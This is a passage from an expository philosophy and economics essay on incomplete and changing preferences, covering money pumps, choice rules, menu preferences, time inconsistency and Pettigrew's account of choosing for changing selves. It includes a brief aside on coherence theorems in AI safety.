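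This precaution protects Omar from losing his breakfast but exposes him to a longer scheme. Suppose he holds a voucher for the mountains without breakfast, and small sums of money wouldn't give him a preference between it and L(0.5). He knows that a dealer will make him up to four offers and will stop as soon as Omar accepts one.

| Offer | What Omar has if he accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The mountains, having paid £10 |
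| 2 | The mountains, having paid £20 |
| 3 | L(0.5) |
| 4 | L(0.5), having paid £10 |

If he refuses all four offers, he keeps the mountains and pays nothing. At offer 4, he has no preference between accepting and refusing, so he might do either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave him with L(0.5) and £10 less, which is worse than plain L(0.5), and couldn't get him anything he prefers to L(0.5). He would accept offer 3 as a precaution. Offer 2 is then a choice between the mountains for £20 and L(0.5), and again he might do either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore lead to his paying £20 for the mountains instead of £10, and couldn't get him anything he prefers to the mountains for £10. So he accepts offer 1 and pays £10 for the holiday he already had.

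If Gustafsson's assumptions are right, this scheme is forcing. One assumption is that when a gap survives a small loss on one side, it also survives some small loss on the other. Another is that rationality is not a matter of luck, so preferences that would force a loss in some possible situation are irrational even for people who will never meet such a dealer. The one critics have attacked is what he calls decision-tree separability, the assumption that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what the agent can still reach. Because of this assumption, Omar ignores at offer 4 the fact that he has just refused to take L(0.5) for free.

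### Rules that avoid the loss

Bewley's rule for agents with incomplete preferences is to keep what they have unless they prefer the alternative. An agent that follows this rule never swaps A+ for B, so it keeps its breakfast. It also refuses all four of the dealer's offers, because it doesn't prefer any of them to having the mountains for free.

Bewley's rule causes trouble when the offers run the other way. Suppose Omar holds a voucher for the mountains without breakfast, and he knows he can swap it for L(0.5) and then swap L(0.5) for the mountains with breakfast. The rule has him refuse the first swap, so he never gets the breakfast. He loses nothing he had, but he ends up with something he likes less than what he could have had. The rule also makes his choices depend heavily on what he starts with. Two people with exactly Omar's preferences, one given the mountains and the other given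 L(0.5), would each keep what they had, and nothing in their preferences explains the difference.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a rule that depends on the agent's past choices instead of its current holding. An agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything it likes less than that option. Omar may swap A+ for B, but he can't then accept A, because he has already given up A+.

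A rule like this would be unattractive if it sometimes made an agent act against its preferences. Thornley argues that it never does if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can reason backwards. Suppose an agent turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because the agent prefers X to Y. The rule would make the agent act against its preferences only if the agent also preferred Y to Z. By transitivity, it would then prefer X to Z as well. Both Y and Z would be worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken X.

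The rule also defeats the dealer. Once Omar has refused L(0.5) at offer 3, he can't accept L(0.5) for £10 at offer 4, and once he has refused to pay £10 for the mountains, he can't agree to pay £20. Refusing offer 1 can now lead only to the mountains for free, which he prefers to the mountains for £10, or to L(0.5), which is no worse. By Gustafsson's own precaution, Omar should therefore refuse offer 1.

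Thornley's rule considers only past options, so it doesn't by itself require Omar to swap the mountains for L(0.5) to reach the breakfast option that comes after it. In Petersen's (2023) *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the agent chooses among whole plans. It discards any plan that is worse than another plan that is or was available, and may choose any of the rest. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards if the agent starts on an acceptable plan without predicting whether it will keep to it. This assumption isn't needed for agents that reason backwards from their own later choices.

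The agent's preferences don't even have to be transitive. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015), which Petersen builds on, argues that rationality requires only that no circle of weak preferences contain a strict one. This is the condition in Gorno and Monteiro's theorem, so when there are finitely many options, the consistency that Petersen relies on to protect an agent from forcing schemes also gives it a one-way utility.

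### Whether the past should matter

Two people could face offer 4 with the same voucher, preferences and options, even though one has just refused L(0.5) when it was free and the other never had that chance. Thornley's rule forbids the first person to accept L(0.5) for £10 but allows the second to. Gustafsson objects that this treats a sunk cost as if it still mattered, since the only reason to avoid paying £10 for L(0.5) was that it had been available for free, which it no longer is.

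Gustafsson makes the same objection to agents with circular preferences who resolve to stick to a plan, and it is much stronger against them. A candidate who planned to refuse all the dean's offers would have to turn down the assistant post at the end, although she prefers it to the full professorship she holds. Omar never has to act against his preferences in this way, because his rule only decides between options when he prefers neither. Gustafsson accepts that this objection does not apply to Omar, and that his own argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to stick to their plans in such cases. But he denies that rationality requires this, since he can't see what would be irrational about deviating.

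The money pump gives only weak support to the prediction that capable agents will end up with complete preferences, because a habit of breaking ties in line with past choices prevents the loss, whether or not it would be irrational to abandon the habit. It is a stronger argument that gaps in preferences are irrational in themselves. A defender of gaps has to say what mistake Omar would make by paying £10 at offer 4, and it is hard to do so without mentioning an offer he can no longer accept. But Gustafsson's position is awkward too, because he has to call Omar's preferences irrational even if Omar always follows the rule and never loses money.

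Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, continuity and the full independence condition all have completeness as a premise. Thornley points out that if the argument for completeness fails, an agent with incomplete preferences can resist these arguments too.

### Whether an agent gains by filling its gaps

Even if nobody can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences, it might do better with complete ones. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) models such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade, and shows how the members could all gain by giving up some of their vetoes. The paper retracts Wentworth's earlier view, in *Why Subagents?* (2019), that there is nothing wrong with an agent that keeps anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom when it has mushroom.

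Their committee is John and David, who share a pizza. David's utilities are 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy. John's are 1 for anchovy, 2 for mushroom and 3 for pepperoni. John vetoes any swap of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any swap of anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose on 100 evenings they have mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, and on another 100 they have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni. With both vetoes in force, they eat 100 mushroom pizzas and 100 anchovy pizzas, which gives David a total utility of 400 and John 300. If they sign a contract giving up both vetoes, they eat 100 anchovy and 100 pepperoni, and the totals rise to 500 and 400. Both gain because the contract in effect replaces the 100 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which they both prefer.

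If the chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni came twice as often, David would lose too much by always giving way, so the contract would require him to give way at random, half the time. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. They conclude that agents would keep making such commitments until a utility function described their behaviour.

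The argument works well against Bewley's rule, which is effectively a veto. It is much less effective against Petersen's, and Petersen rejects the claim that gaps in preferences lead agents into inferior strategies. An agent that compared plans for all 200 evenings would see that accepting both kinds of swap is better than refusing both, under David's utilities and under John's. It would accept them without any contract, and its gaps would remain. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agents are oddly short-sighted, ignoring the future when they trade but not when they sign contracts. They suggest that a designer, or evolution, might supply the missing foresight. They also assume that John and David expect the same offers, and they present the argument as a sketch for others to make rigorous.

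An agent that commits to a plan may still come to look as if it has complete preferences. Petersen gives the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict the rest of its behaviour by assuming it prefers hay. Petersen replies that the mule could just as well have set off for the water, and that its choice creates no preference. When unforeseen options appear, the agent's past choices can settle some comparisons, but Petersen proved that some choices always remain open. A commenter on the essay objected that an agent which picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete has merely filled the gaps in its preferences all at once.

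If the reader is right, or if John and David sign their contract, a utility function describes what the agent does from then on. But the agent's original preferences didn't determine which function it would be. The mule might have gone for the water, and Wentworth and Lorell leave open which of the possible contracts a committee would choose.

Part of this debate arose in AI safety, where researchers often cited "coherence theorems" to argue that an advanced AI system would act as if it maximised a utility function. Any other agent, they argued, would adopt strategies that were worse, by its own preferences, than others available to it. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's don't deal with such strategies, and the one that comes closest, the complete class theorem, assumes complete preferences. Thornley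 has also proposed building gaps into AI systems' preferences so that they would be willing to shut down when someone presses a button. The proposal depends on the gaps lasting, which is why Petersen, and also Wentworth and Lorell, care whether agents tend to fill them.

### The argument from value

Defenders of incomplete preferences also offer examples in which such preferences seem rational. Bales and colleagues imagine someone who can save either her mother from a flood or her father from an avalanche, but not both, and who has no preference about which. Then she remembers that the government offers free grief counselling to the families of flood victims but not avalanche victims. This slightly favours saving her father, but it doesn't settle the matter, so by the small-improvement test she isn't indifferent. Most people would not think her irrational for remaining torn. The same is true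 when little is at stake. Someone torn between bowling and a picnic can reasonably remain torn after the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents.

Bales and colleagues add that people have finite minds, while completeness requires a consistent ranking of infinitely many possible outcomes. Gustafsson has a good answer, which is that an agent has complete preferences if it would rank any two options on comparing them, just as a calculator can work out any sum without storing every sum. This answer doesn't help with the parents, however, because the daughter has already compared the options and still has no ranking.

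Her state can be described in more than one way. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good, in which case they are on a par. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems the greater artist, and a slightly better Mozart still wouldn't seem greater than Michelangelo, so they aren't equals. But Mozart is plainly greater than a very bad sculptor, and we can imagine that sculptor improving by small steps until he matches Michelangelo. Chang holds that no small step could turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equal. Critics reply that the same reasoning would prove that nobody goes bald, since losing one hair never makes a person bald.

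The preferences may instead be indeterminate. Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) considers someone choosing between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer, and contrasts the view that her preferences have a gap with the view that it is indeterminate what they are. On the second view, it may be true that she ranks the careers somehow, though there is no fact about which ranking is hers.

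She has no single utility function under either description. Assigning one number to each career cannot represent parity or a gap in her preferences, and Bales and colleagues treat the two alike. If her preferences are indeterminate, several utility functions are equally good candidates, and no fact about her determines which is correct.

### Hare's problem

Even if an agent may rationally lack a preference between some options, it still needs to know how to choose between gambles on them. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raised a problem about people who still have no preference between two options after either one is slightly improved. The woman with job offers in Leeds and Lyon is in this position, since an extra £500 a year on either job doesn't settle her choice. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin to decide which offer goes into a white envelope and which into a blue one, and adds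 £500 a year to whichever job is in the white envelope. She has to pick an envelope without knowing how the coin landed.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| White envelope | Leeds with £500 more | Lyon with £500 more |
| Blue envelope | Lyon | Leeds |

It seems obvious that she should take the white envelope, because both give her an even chance of each job and the white one adds £500 whatever happens. Hare leans towards prospectism, a theory based on every way of filling the gaps in her preferences that fits expected utility theory. The white envelope has the higher expected utility under all of them, so prospectism implies that she must take it. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) refines the theory to meet an objection by Martin Peterson.

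Yet however the coin landed, she doesn't prefer what is in the white envelope to what is in the blue one. If it landed heads, the choice is between Leeds with £500 more and Lyon, and if it landed tails, the choice is between Lyon with £500 more and Leeds. She can't compare the options in either case. Bales and colleagues hold that an option is permissible if, in every possible state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. This principle, which they call Competitiveness, allows her to take the blue envelope, so they reject prospectism.

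Their principle conflicts with two assumptions taken together. The first is independence, which implies that replacing Leeds with a better-paid Leeds improves a coin toss between Leeds and Lyon, and that doing the same for Lyon improves it again. The second is that an envelope's value to her depends only on her chances of getting each job. If both hold, she must strictly prefer the white envelope. Every theory that represents her by a set of utility functions in the manner of Dubra and colleagues has this result. Anyone who defends taking the blue envelope must either reject independence or hold that it matters to her which job goes with which side of the coin, in addition to her chances of getting each.

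Bales and colleagues also find a stronger principle plausible, though they don't rely on it against Hare. It requires an agent to choose an option that is never worse than the alternatives if there are others that sometimes are. Applied to pairs of options, this leads in a circle. Suppose the woman can have one of the following, with a coin toss deciding the outcome of the mixed ones:

- Lyon for certain
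- Lyon with £500 less on heads, Leeds with £500 more on tails
- Leeds for certain
- Leeds with £500 less on heads, Lyon with £500 more on tails

She must choose each option on this list over the one below it, because its result is better if the coin lands one way and incomparable if it lands the other. But for the same reason, she must choose the last option over the first. If what she must choose shows what she ought to prefer, the principle gives her the kind of cyclic preferences that let the dean collect his $20. Competitiveness itself avoids this problem because it only permits choices and doesn't require them.

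In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) favour taking the white envelope. They defend the principle that an agent must prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of outcomes she prefers. They also reject two standard arguments for the opposite view, one based on what the agent would think with full information and the other on the idea that final outcomes matter most. If they are right, the woman's inability to compare Leeds with Lyon does not extend to the envelopes, and a set of utility functions is enough to determine which she should take.

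## Formal models of preferences that change over time

Omar's preferences have gaps, but they don't change from one offer to the next. Other agents can rank every option on any given day, but rank them differently a month later. For these agents, "the agent's utility function" could mean the function for a particular date or something that stays fixed while their choices change. Economists and philosophers have built models of both.

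### A utility function for each date

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who plans her consumption over many dates and can revise the plan at any time. If c_t is what she consumes on date t, then on date τ she ranks plans by

U_τ = Σ λ(t − τ) u(c_t, t).

Here u measures how much she values consuming that amount on that date, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the date is, with λ(0) = 1. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne next 26 September. He may care about that date because it is his birthday, which is part of u and stays the same as the day approaches. He may also care about it more once it is near, which is part of λ.

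Suppose Leila counts an immediate reward in full and any delayed reward at half its value, however long the delay. She can have either 100 units of utility on day 10 or 150 on day 11.

| Date | Value of 100 on day 10 | Value of 150 on day 11 | Leila prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today (day 0) | 50 | 75 | 150 on day 11 |
| Day 10 | 100 | 75 | 100 on day 10 |

Today she plans to wait for the 150, but on day 10 she takes the 100, although she has learned nothing new. This reversal is called dynamic inconsistency. Her preferences are complete and transitive on both dates, and a different utility function represents them on each date. The two functions rank the same two rewards in opposite orders, so neither is a rescaling of the other.

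Strotz proved that a person is sure to confirm her earlier plans only if the weights fall by the same proportion with each unit of delay, so that λ(t − τ) = k^(t − τ) for some constant k. Each passing day then multiplies the weights of all future dates by the same number. This only rescales them, so the functions for all the dates amount to one function. If Leila took 10% off for each day of delay, the rewards would be worth about 35 and 47 to her today, and 100 and 135 on day 10, so she would prefer the later reward on both dates. Heavy discounting doesn't cause inconsistency. If she halved a reward's value for every day of delay, she would prefer the 100 both today and on day 10.

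### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

Leila's outcome depends on whether she foresees her change of mind and whether she can prevent it. Economists call an agent naive if it expects to keep to its plans and sophisticated if it correctly predicts that it won't. Suppose that today Leila can exchange the choice between the 100 and the 150 for a guaranteed 120 on day 12, which is worth 60 to her now.

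| Leila is | What she expects on day 10 | What she does today | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | To wait for the 150 (worth 75 today) | Turns down the 120 | 100 |
| Sophisticated, unable to bind herself | To take the 100 (worth 50 today) | Accepts the 120 | 120 |
| Sophisticated, able to bind herself | To have no choice but to wait | Binds herself to the 150 | 150 |

If the 120 were not on offer, a sophisticated Leila would give up as much as 25 units today to be bound, the difference between 75 and 50. Strotz begins his paper with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him up. In a milder case, Strotz had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought people would commit themselves more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. His evidence was everyday observation of this kind, without measurements.

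It can be hard to tell from someone's behaviour that she has more than one utility function. Suppose Leila has 120 units of food to last three days, and the utility of a day's food is the logarithm of the amount. She again gives every future day half the weight of the current day. Her best plan on day 1 is to eat 60, 30 and 30. On day 2 she has 60 left and gives that day twice the weight of day 3, so she eats 40 and leaves 20. A sophisticated Leila knows on day 1 that she will eat two-thirds of whatever she leaves. With logarithmic utility, this doesn't affect how much she wants to leave, so she also eats 60, 40 and 20. The economist Robert Pollak proved in 1968 that naive and sophisticated agents always behave alike with logarithmic utility.

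Someone with an unchanging function that gives the three days weights of 3, 2 and 1 would eat the same amounts as Leila, without revising a plan. An observer could identify the sophisticated Leila by offering to lock in equal rations for the last two days. She would give up about 3.5 of her 120 units for this, while the person with the unchanging function would give up nothing. A naive Leila would also give up nothing, because she expects to eat equal amounts on those days anyway.

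Strotz thought that a sophisticated planner who could not commit herself would act as if she discounted at a constant rate, equal to the rate at which her true weights fall at the present moment. Pollak showed that this is wrong in general, but Strotz's explanation of why a person has many utility functions still holds. Leila has a different function for each date, but they all follow from one λ and one u, which never change. Strotz compared a person over time to an infinity of individuals, which raises the separate question of whose wishes should count.

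### Stable tastes and accumulated experience

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that economists should explain behavior without any appeal to changes in taste. In their model, people want basic things such as the enjoyment of music, which they produce from goods, time and skill. Their tastes for these things stay fixed, but past consumption changes their skill and therefore which goods they buy.

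Suppose an evening at the cinema always gives 2 units of enjoyment, while an evening at the opera gives 1 unit plus 1 more for each earlier evening spent there. A beginner who thinks only about tonight goes to the cinema. Someone who has been to the opera twice goes again, because a third visit gives her 3 units. Both maximise enjoyment with the same utility function. A beginner who looks ahead over five evenings would choose the opera from the start, because it gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units against 10 for the cinema. She accepts less enjoyment on the first evening to get more from later visits, which may look like acting against her tastes.

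The model therefore has one utility function over the basic things and a ranking of tickets that shifts with experience. Stigler and Becker treated heroin similarly. They supposed that people use heroin to produce euphoria, and that using it makes euphoria harder to produce later. If users want euphoria almost regardless of how hard it is to produce, they take more and more heroin while their tastes stay the same. This account attributes changes in fashion to a stable desire for social distinction, which last year's clothes no longer provide.

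Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, find the account of fashion instructive but doubt that assuming stable tastes works everywhere. If preferences are states of the brain, it would be surprising if heroin, which acts on the brain, left them all intact. Growing up and pregnancy may also affect preferences physically. Stigler and Becker argued mainly that no other approach was as general or powerful. But a model that allows tastes to change is more general, since it includes stable tastes as a special case. The advantage of assuming stable tastes must therefore be simplicity, and each added assumption about euphoria or distinction reduces it. The approach is most convincing where the accumulated experience can be measured separately, as with a count of visits to the opera.

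### Learning one's own utility function

In their work on "adaptive utility" in the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot modeled an agent that is unsure of its own utility function. The agent assigns a probability to each function in a fixed set, chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility, and updates the probabilities after experiencing the results. This is a formal version of Pettigrew's view of untasted Vegemite.

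Suppose a woman values dry toast at 0 and toast with jam at 5. She thinks there is a 0.3 chance that Vegemite on toast is worth 10 to her and a 0.7 chance that it is worth 2. Its expected value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so for a single breakfast she chooses jam. If she has ten breakfasts, she should try the Vegemite first. With probability 0.3 she will like it and eat it every day, for a total of 100. Otherwise she will get 2 from the first breakfast and 45 from nine breakfasts with jam, for a total of 47. The expected total is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 47 = 62.9, compared with 50 for jam every day.

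In the model, her preferences never change, though an observer who sees her choose jam when offered a single breakfast, and Vegemite every morning after her first taste, might conclude that they have. She has one function throughout, which gives a value to each food under each taste she might turn out to have, and she carries out the plan she made at the start. The calculation assumes that toast and jam each have the same value under both possible functions. Without this assumption, averaging 10 and 2 would not make sense, because each function is unique only up to rescaling.

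The model also requires that, before the first bite, the average of the values she might discover equal her present estimate of 4.4. She can hope to find that she likes Vegemite, but she can't be confident that she will and still rate it at 4.4. An acquired taste is therefore hard to describe as a discovery. Someone who dislikes her first ten olives and loves the hundredth was probably not mistaken about the first ten.

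*Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) gives two other cases that the model misses. In the first, a woman who prefers fish to soup has never heard of turmeric. She eats a delicious soup, learns that it contains turmeric, and now prefers soup with turmeric to fish. She could not have given a probability to liking an ingredient she had never thought of. In the second, a smoker quits so that his friends will stop nagging him. He still craves cigarettes at first, but after some months he finds smoking repellent, although he has discovered nothing new. The paper models such cases by adding the new preference directly and giving up as few of the old ones as consistency allows. At each date the agent has a partial list of preferences, which need not determine a utility function.

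### What a preference for larger menus reveals

An agent that expects its tastes to change but doesn't know how has a reason to keep its options open. In 1979 the economist David Kreps showed how to infer an agent's possible future tastes from its choices between menus, where it picks a menu now and a dish from that menu later.

Suppose a diner is booking a restaurant for a date months away. If she knew that she would want fish, a menu with both fish and steak would be no better for her than one with fish alone. If she strictly prefers the menu with both dishes to either dish alone, no single utility function over dishes explains it. Kreps's theorem applies to a complete and transitive ranking of menus made from finitely many dishes. The ranking must meet two further conditions:

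- Adding dishes never makes a menu worse.
- If adding some dishes to a menu makes no difference, adding them still makes no difference after the menu has been enlarged in other ways.

Kreps proved that the agent then acts as if it had a set S of possible future tastes and valued a menu x by

V(x) = Σ_(s in S) max_(b in x) U(b, s).

The agent values a menu by adding up the utility of its best dish under each possible taste s. Suppose the diner has two possible tastes. Under the first, fish is worth 3 and steak 0, and under the second, fish is worth 0 and steak 2. A menu with only fish is then worth 3 + 0 = 3, one with only steak 0 + 2 = 2, and one with both 3 + 2 = 5. She has one utility function over menus now and a set of utility functions over dishes for later. Omar's set described comparisons he could not make, but the diner can already rank every menu, and her set describes tastes she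 might come to have.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini pointed out in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* that Kreps's theorem doesn't determine the set of tastes. Suppose there are three dishes and the diner simply prefers longer menus. The table gives two sets of tastes, built to match an example in their paper.

| | Fish | Steak | Risotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, taste a | 2 | 1 | 1 |
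| Set 1, taste b | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Set 1, taste c | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Set 2, taste a | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Set 2, taste b | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Set 2, taste c | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With the first set of tastes, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6. With the second, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. Both sets therefore rank the menus by number of dishes, although they have no taste in common.

Dekel and colleagues solved the problem by allowing lotteries on the menu. For example, a coin toss between fish and steak could be added to a menu that offers either fish or a coin toss between steak and risotto. With the first set of tastes, the menu is worth 5 with or without the addition. With the second, under taste b, the new toss is worth 1.5 and the other items are worth 1, so the menu's value rises from 4.5 to 5. A diner who would pay for the addition therefore can't have the first set of tastes.

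"Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space" (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) proves that if every possible future taste fits expected utility theory, an agent's choices between menus of lotteries determine the set of those tastes. Apart from technical conditions, this mainly requires that the agent doesn't care whether it may also randomise among the items on a menu. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) later corrected two of the paper's other theorems, which needed stronger conditions. One of these covers an additive formula, which values a menu by summing over the possible future tastes. This formula needs no extra condition if the agent never objects to having items added to a menu.

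Menu choices reveal the possible tastes but not how likely each one is. In the two-dish example, the 3 could come from a 0.5 chance of wanting fish and a strength of desire of 6, or from a 0.75 chance and a strength of 4. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, used outside information to separate the chance of each taste from its strength. In the version published as *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), the chance of each taste depends on an observable circumstance, but its utilities do not.

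Suppose the circumstance is the weather, and the chances of hot and cold weather are known. On hot days, fish contributes 3 to the value of a menu and steak contributes 2. On cold days, fish contributes 1.5 and steak 4. Only one combination of chances and strengths fits all four numbers: the chance of wanting fish is 2/3 on hot days and 1/3 on cold days, and the strengths are 4.5 for fish and 6 for steak. This result depends on the assumption that cold weather makes the diner want steak more often but no more intensely. *Dynamic preference for flexibility* (Sadowski and Krishna, 2014) extends the approach to many periods and proves that behaviour in its model identifies both the discount factor and the process by which beliefs about future tastes evolve.

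The set of possible tastes can itself change. *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice* (Kraus and Sagi, 1999) showed that if an agent is consistent over time in the paper's sense, the set that bounds its potential tastes can shrink but not grow. The woman who discovered turmeric is not consistent in this sense, since she acquired a taste she had never considered possible.

Some people prefer shorter menus, like a dieter who avoids restaurants that serve cake. Dekel and colleagues allow for this by letting some future tastes count negatively, so that satisfying them makes a menu worse. Strotz's sophisticated agent also prefers shorter menus, but it doesn't fit their model. Suppose Leila will choose on day 10 between a reward that day and a reward of 150 on day 11. If the early reward is just under 75, she will wait, and the menu is worth 75 to her today. If it is just over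 75, she will take it, and the menu is worth about 37.5 to her today. A tiny change in one item halves the value of the menu, which violates the continuity condition that Dekel and colleagues assume.

### Preferences that follow from reasons

Dietrich and List, whose defence of mental states in economics came up earlier, published a model in 2013 in which preferences change when different considerations begin to move the agent. Each option has various properties, and at any time only some of them motivate the agent. If M is the set of motivating properties, write x_M for the properties in M that option x has. Underneath lies a fixed ranking of bundles of properties, and

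x ≽ y when M motivates the agent, if and only if x_M ranks at least as high as y_M.

The man who adopted a child and came to prefer family evenings to evenings with friends can illustrate this. An evening with friends offers good conversation, and an evening at home offers a child's bedtime. His fixed ranking of bundles puts bedtime above conversation and conversation above nothing. Before the adoption, bedtimes did not motivate him, so he was comparing conversation with nothing and preferred to see his friends. Afterwards both properties motivated him, so he preferred to stay at home, even though his ranking of bundles had not changed.

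Dietrich and List proved that a single ranking of bundles of properties can generate an agent's preferences under every set of motivating properties. This holds if the preferences meet two conditions, given a mild assumption about which sets can occur. First, the agent must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, when a new property begins to motivate the agent, the agent must not change how it ranks two options that both lack that property. If the ranking of bundles is complete and transitive, a utility function can represent it, and the agent then has a separate utility function over options for each set of motivating properties.

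Strohmaier and Messerli note that the model doesn't cover agents who fill a gap in their preferences or develop a new gap. It wouldn't apply, for example, if the woman with offers in Leeds and Lyon came to prefer Lyon after months without a view. The model also doesn't explain why a property starts to motivate someone. If an observer can learn what motivates the man only by watching how he spends his evenings, the observer can explain almost any change by adding a property to the list.

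### The cost of redescription

Most of these models obtain a fixed utility function by changing what it is defined over. Stigler and Becker define it over enjoyment instead of tickets, Cyert and DeGroot over foods under each possible taste instead of foods alone, and Dietrich and List over bundles of properties instead of evenings. A critic in Mises Daily complained that Stigler and Becker had defined changes in taste out of existence.

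Taken to its limit, the method always succeeds. Suppose an outcome is the agent's whole history, including everything it does. Take any behaviour at all, described by a rule that gives the agent's next act after every possible history so far. Define

u(h) = 1 if every act in history h follows the rule, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

The agent is certain to get a utility of 1 if it follows the rule and gets 0 if it ever departs from it, so following the rule maximises expected utility. This is true of Leila's broken plan, and of the job candidate who paid the dean three times to get back the contract she started with. If every possible behaviour maximises some function of this kind, we can't predict what an agent will do from the fact that it has one, and we would need to know its behaviour already to write the function down.

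One response is to accept only utility functions that are much simpler than a full list of the agent's acts. Another is to restrict what counts as an outcome, so that some behaviour no longer fits. Stigler and Becker's model rules out some behaviour if it requires two people with the same past, skills and circumstances to choose alike. Kreps's model rules out paying to have a dish removed from the menu. Dietrich and List's model rules out a man reversing his ranking of two lunches unrelated to children once bedtimes begin to matter to him.

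Whether a single utility function fits Leila's choices depends on how outcomes are restricted. If outcomes are only amounts of reward on given dates, no single function fits both her wish today to be bound to the 150 and her choice of the 100 on day 10. But if resisting a reward within reach is unpleasant, and outcomes can include that effort, being bound to the 150 could be worth 75 to her, taking the 100 could be worth 50, and waiting for the 150 by willpower could be worth 45. One function then explains why she pays to be bound and why she gives in if she isn't. Dekel and colleagues discuss a similar theory of temptation by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer.

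This redescription differs from the trivial one because it leads to a prediction that Strotz's model does not. Suppose the early reward is only 70, and Leila would turn it down on day 10 even if she were free to take it. In Strotz's model, the option makes no difference to her, so she would pay nothing today to have it removed. If resisting it takes effort, she would pay to have it removed.

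## How to choose when one's values will change

Leila's preferences reverse on day 10 whatever she does beforehand. Other people face choices that will change what they value, and they have to decide which of their utility functions to use. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Aneri, who has been offered a job as a conservation officer and a place to train as a police officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. The conservation job allows some self-direction and the police job very little, so conservation suits her current values better. But she knows that people tend to adopt values that fit their work. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity much more, and police work will then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

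Aneri may have a well-defined utility function at every date, but her current one and the one she would have as an officer rank the jobs in opposite orders.

Aneri could use her present utility function. The philosopher Sarah Moss suggested to Pettigrew that Aneri's present utilities can already reflect how much she cares about what she will want later, so there seems to be nothing left to work out. Pettigrew agrees that this would be right if a utility function only summarised preferences. But he takes the mental-state reading, on which Aneri's liking for self-direction is separate from the consideration she owes her later wishes. He therefore distinguishes her local utilities, which record what she values at a given time, from the utilities she should use to make decisions, and asks how the second should depend on the first. Even on the summary reading, Aneri still has to form a preference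 between the jobs, and the theory gives no method for doing so.

### Three ways to avoid a compromise

One proposal, in line with Stigler and Becker's account of stable tastes, is that Aneri's utility function never really changes. Pettigrew accepts this for someone who enjoys lemon sorbet more on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream more on Fridays, because only the source of his pleasure changes. For this to be true of Aneri, she would always have to value something like getting what she endorses at the time. We would then score each moment of her career by the values she holds at that moment.

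Pettigrew objects that this proposal gives too much weight to satisfaction in the moment. He imagines a writer, Chinara, who longs to have written a novel but doesn't much care for writing, and who will stop caring about the achievement once she finishes the book. At no moment does she get what she then wants, so the proposal counts against writing the novel. Yet it seems rational for her to work towards something she values. The proposal also makes it too easy to abandon one's values. It requires Aneri to join the police, and it would require her to take any job, however much it changed her, if it would satisfy her new values slightly better than the alternative would satisfy her present ones.

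Another approach is to rank the utility functions themselves. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to this in 2006. It works for Giang, who values seriousness and dismisses frivolity but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. He can spend time with a friend who has the balance he admires. But Aneri's wishes about her values may change along with those values. She may be glad today that she prizes self-direction, then be glad as an officer that she no longer does. Appealing to a third level of wishes raises the same question. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher level should prevail. If Giang's wishes about his values conflict with those values, he could resolve the conflict by changing either.

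The remaining proposal is that there is one true utility function and that people's values reflect their opinions about it. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood defends a similar view. Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is 20 and may join the army. She thinks it equally likely that a soldier's life is objectively worth 9 or 1, so she values it at 5. At 30, she will be 90% confident in one of these figures and will value that life at either 8.2 or 1.8. If she thinks these two outcomes equally likely, the value she expects to give it is also 5, so she gets the same answer whether she uses her present values or her expected future ones.

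This would turn Aneri's problem into the familiar problem of how to learn from people who disagree with us. Pettigrew rejects it because it requires too many objective facts. Most people accept that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger, but the proposal also requires there to be a fact about exactly how much better self-direction is than conformity, or physics than playing in a band.

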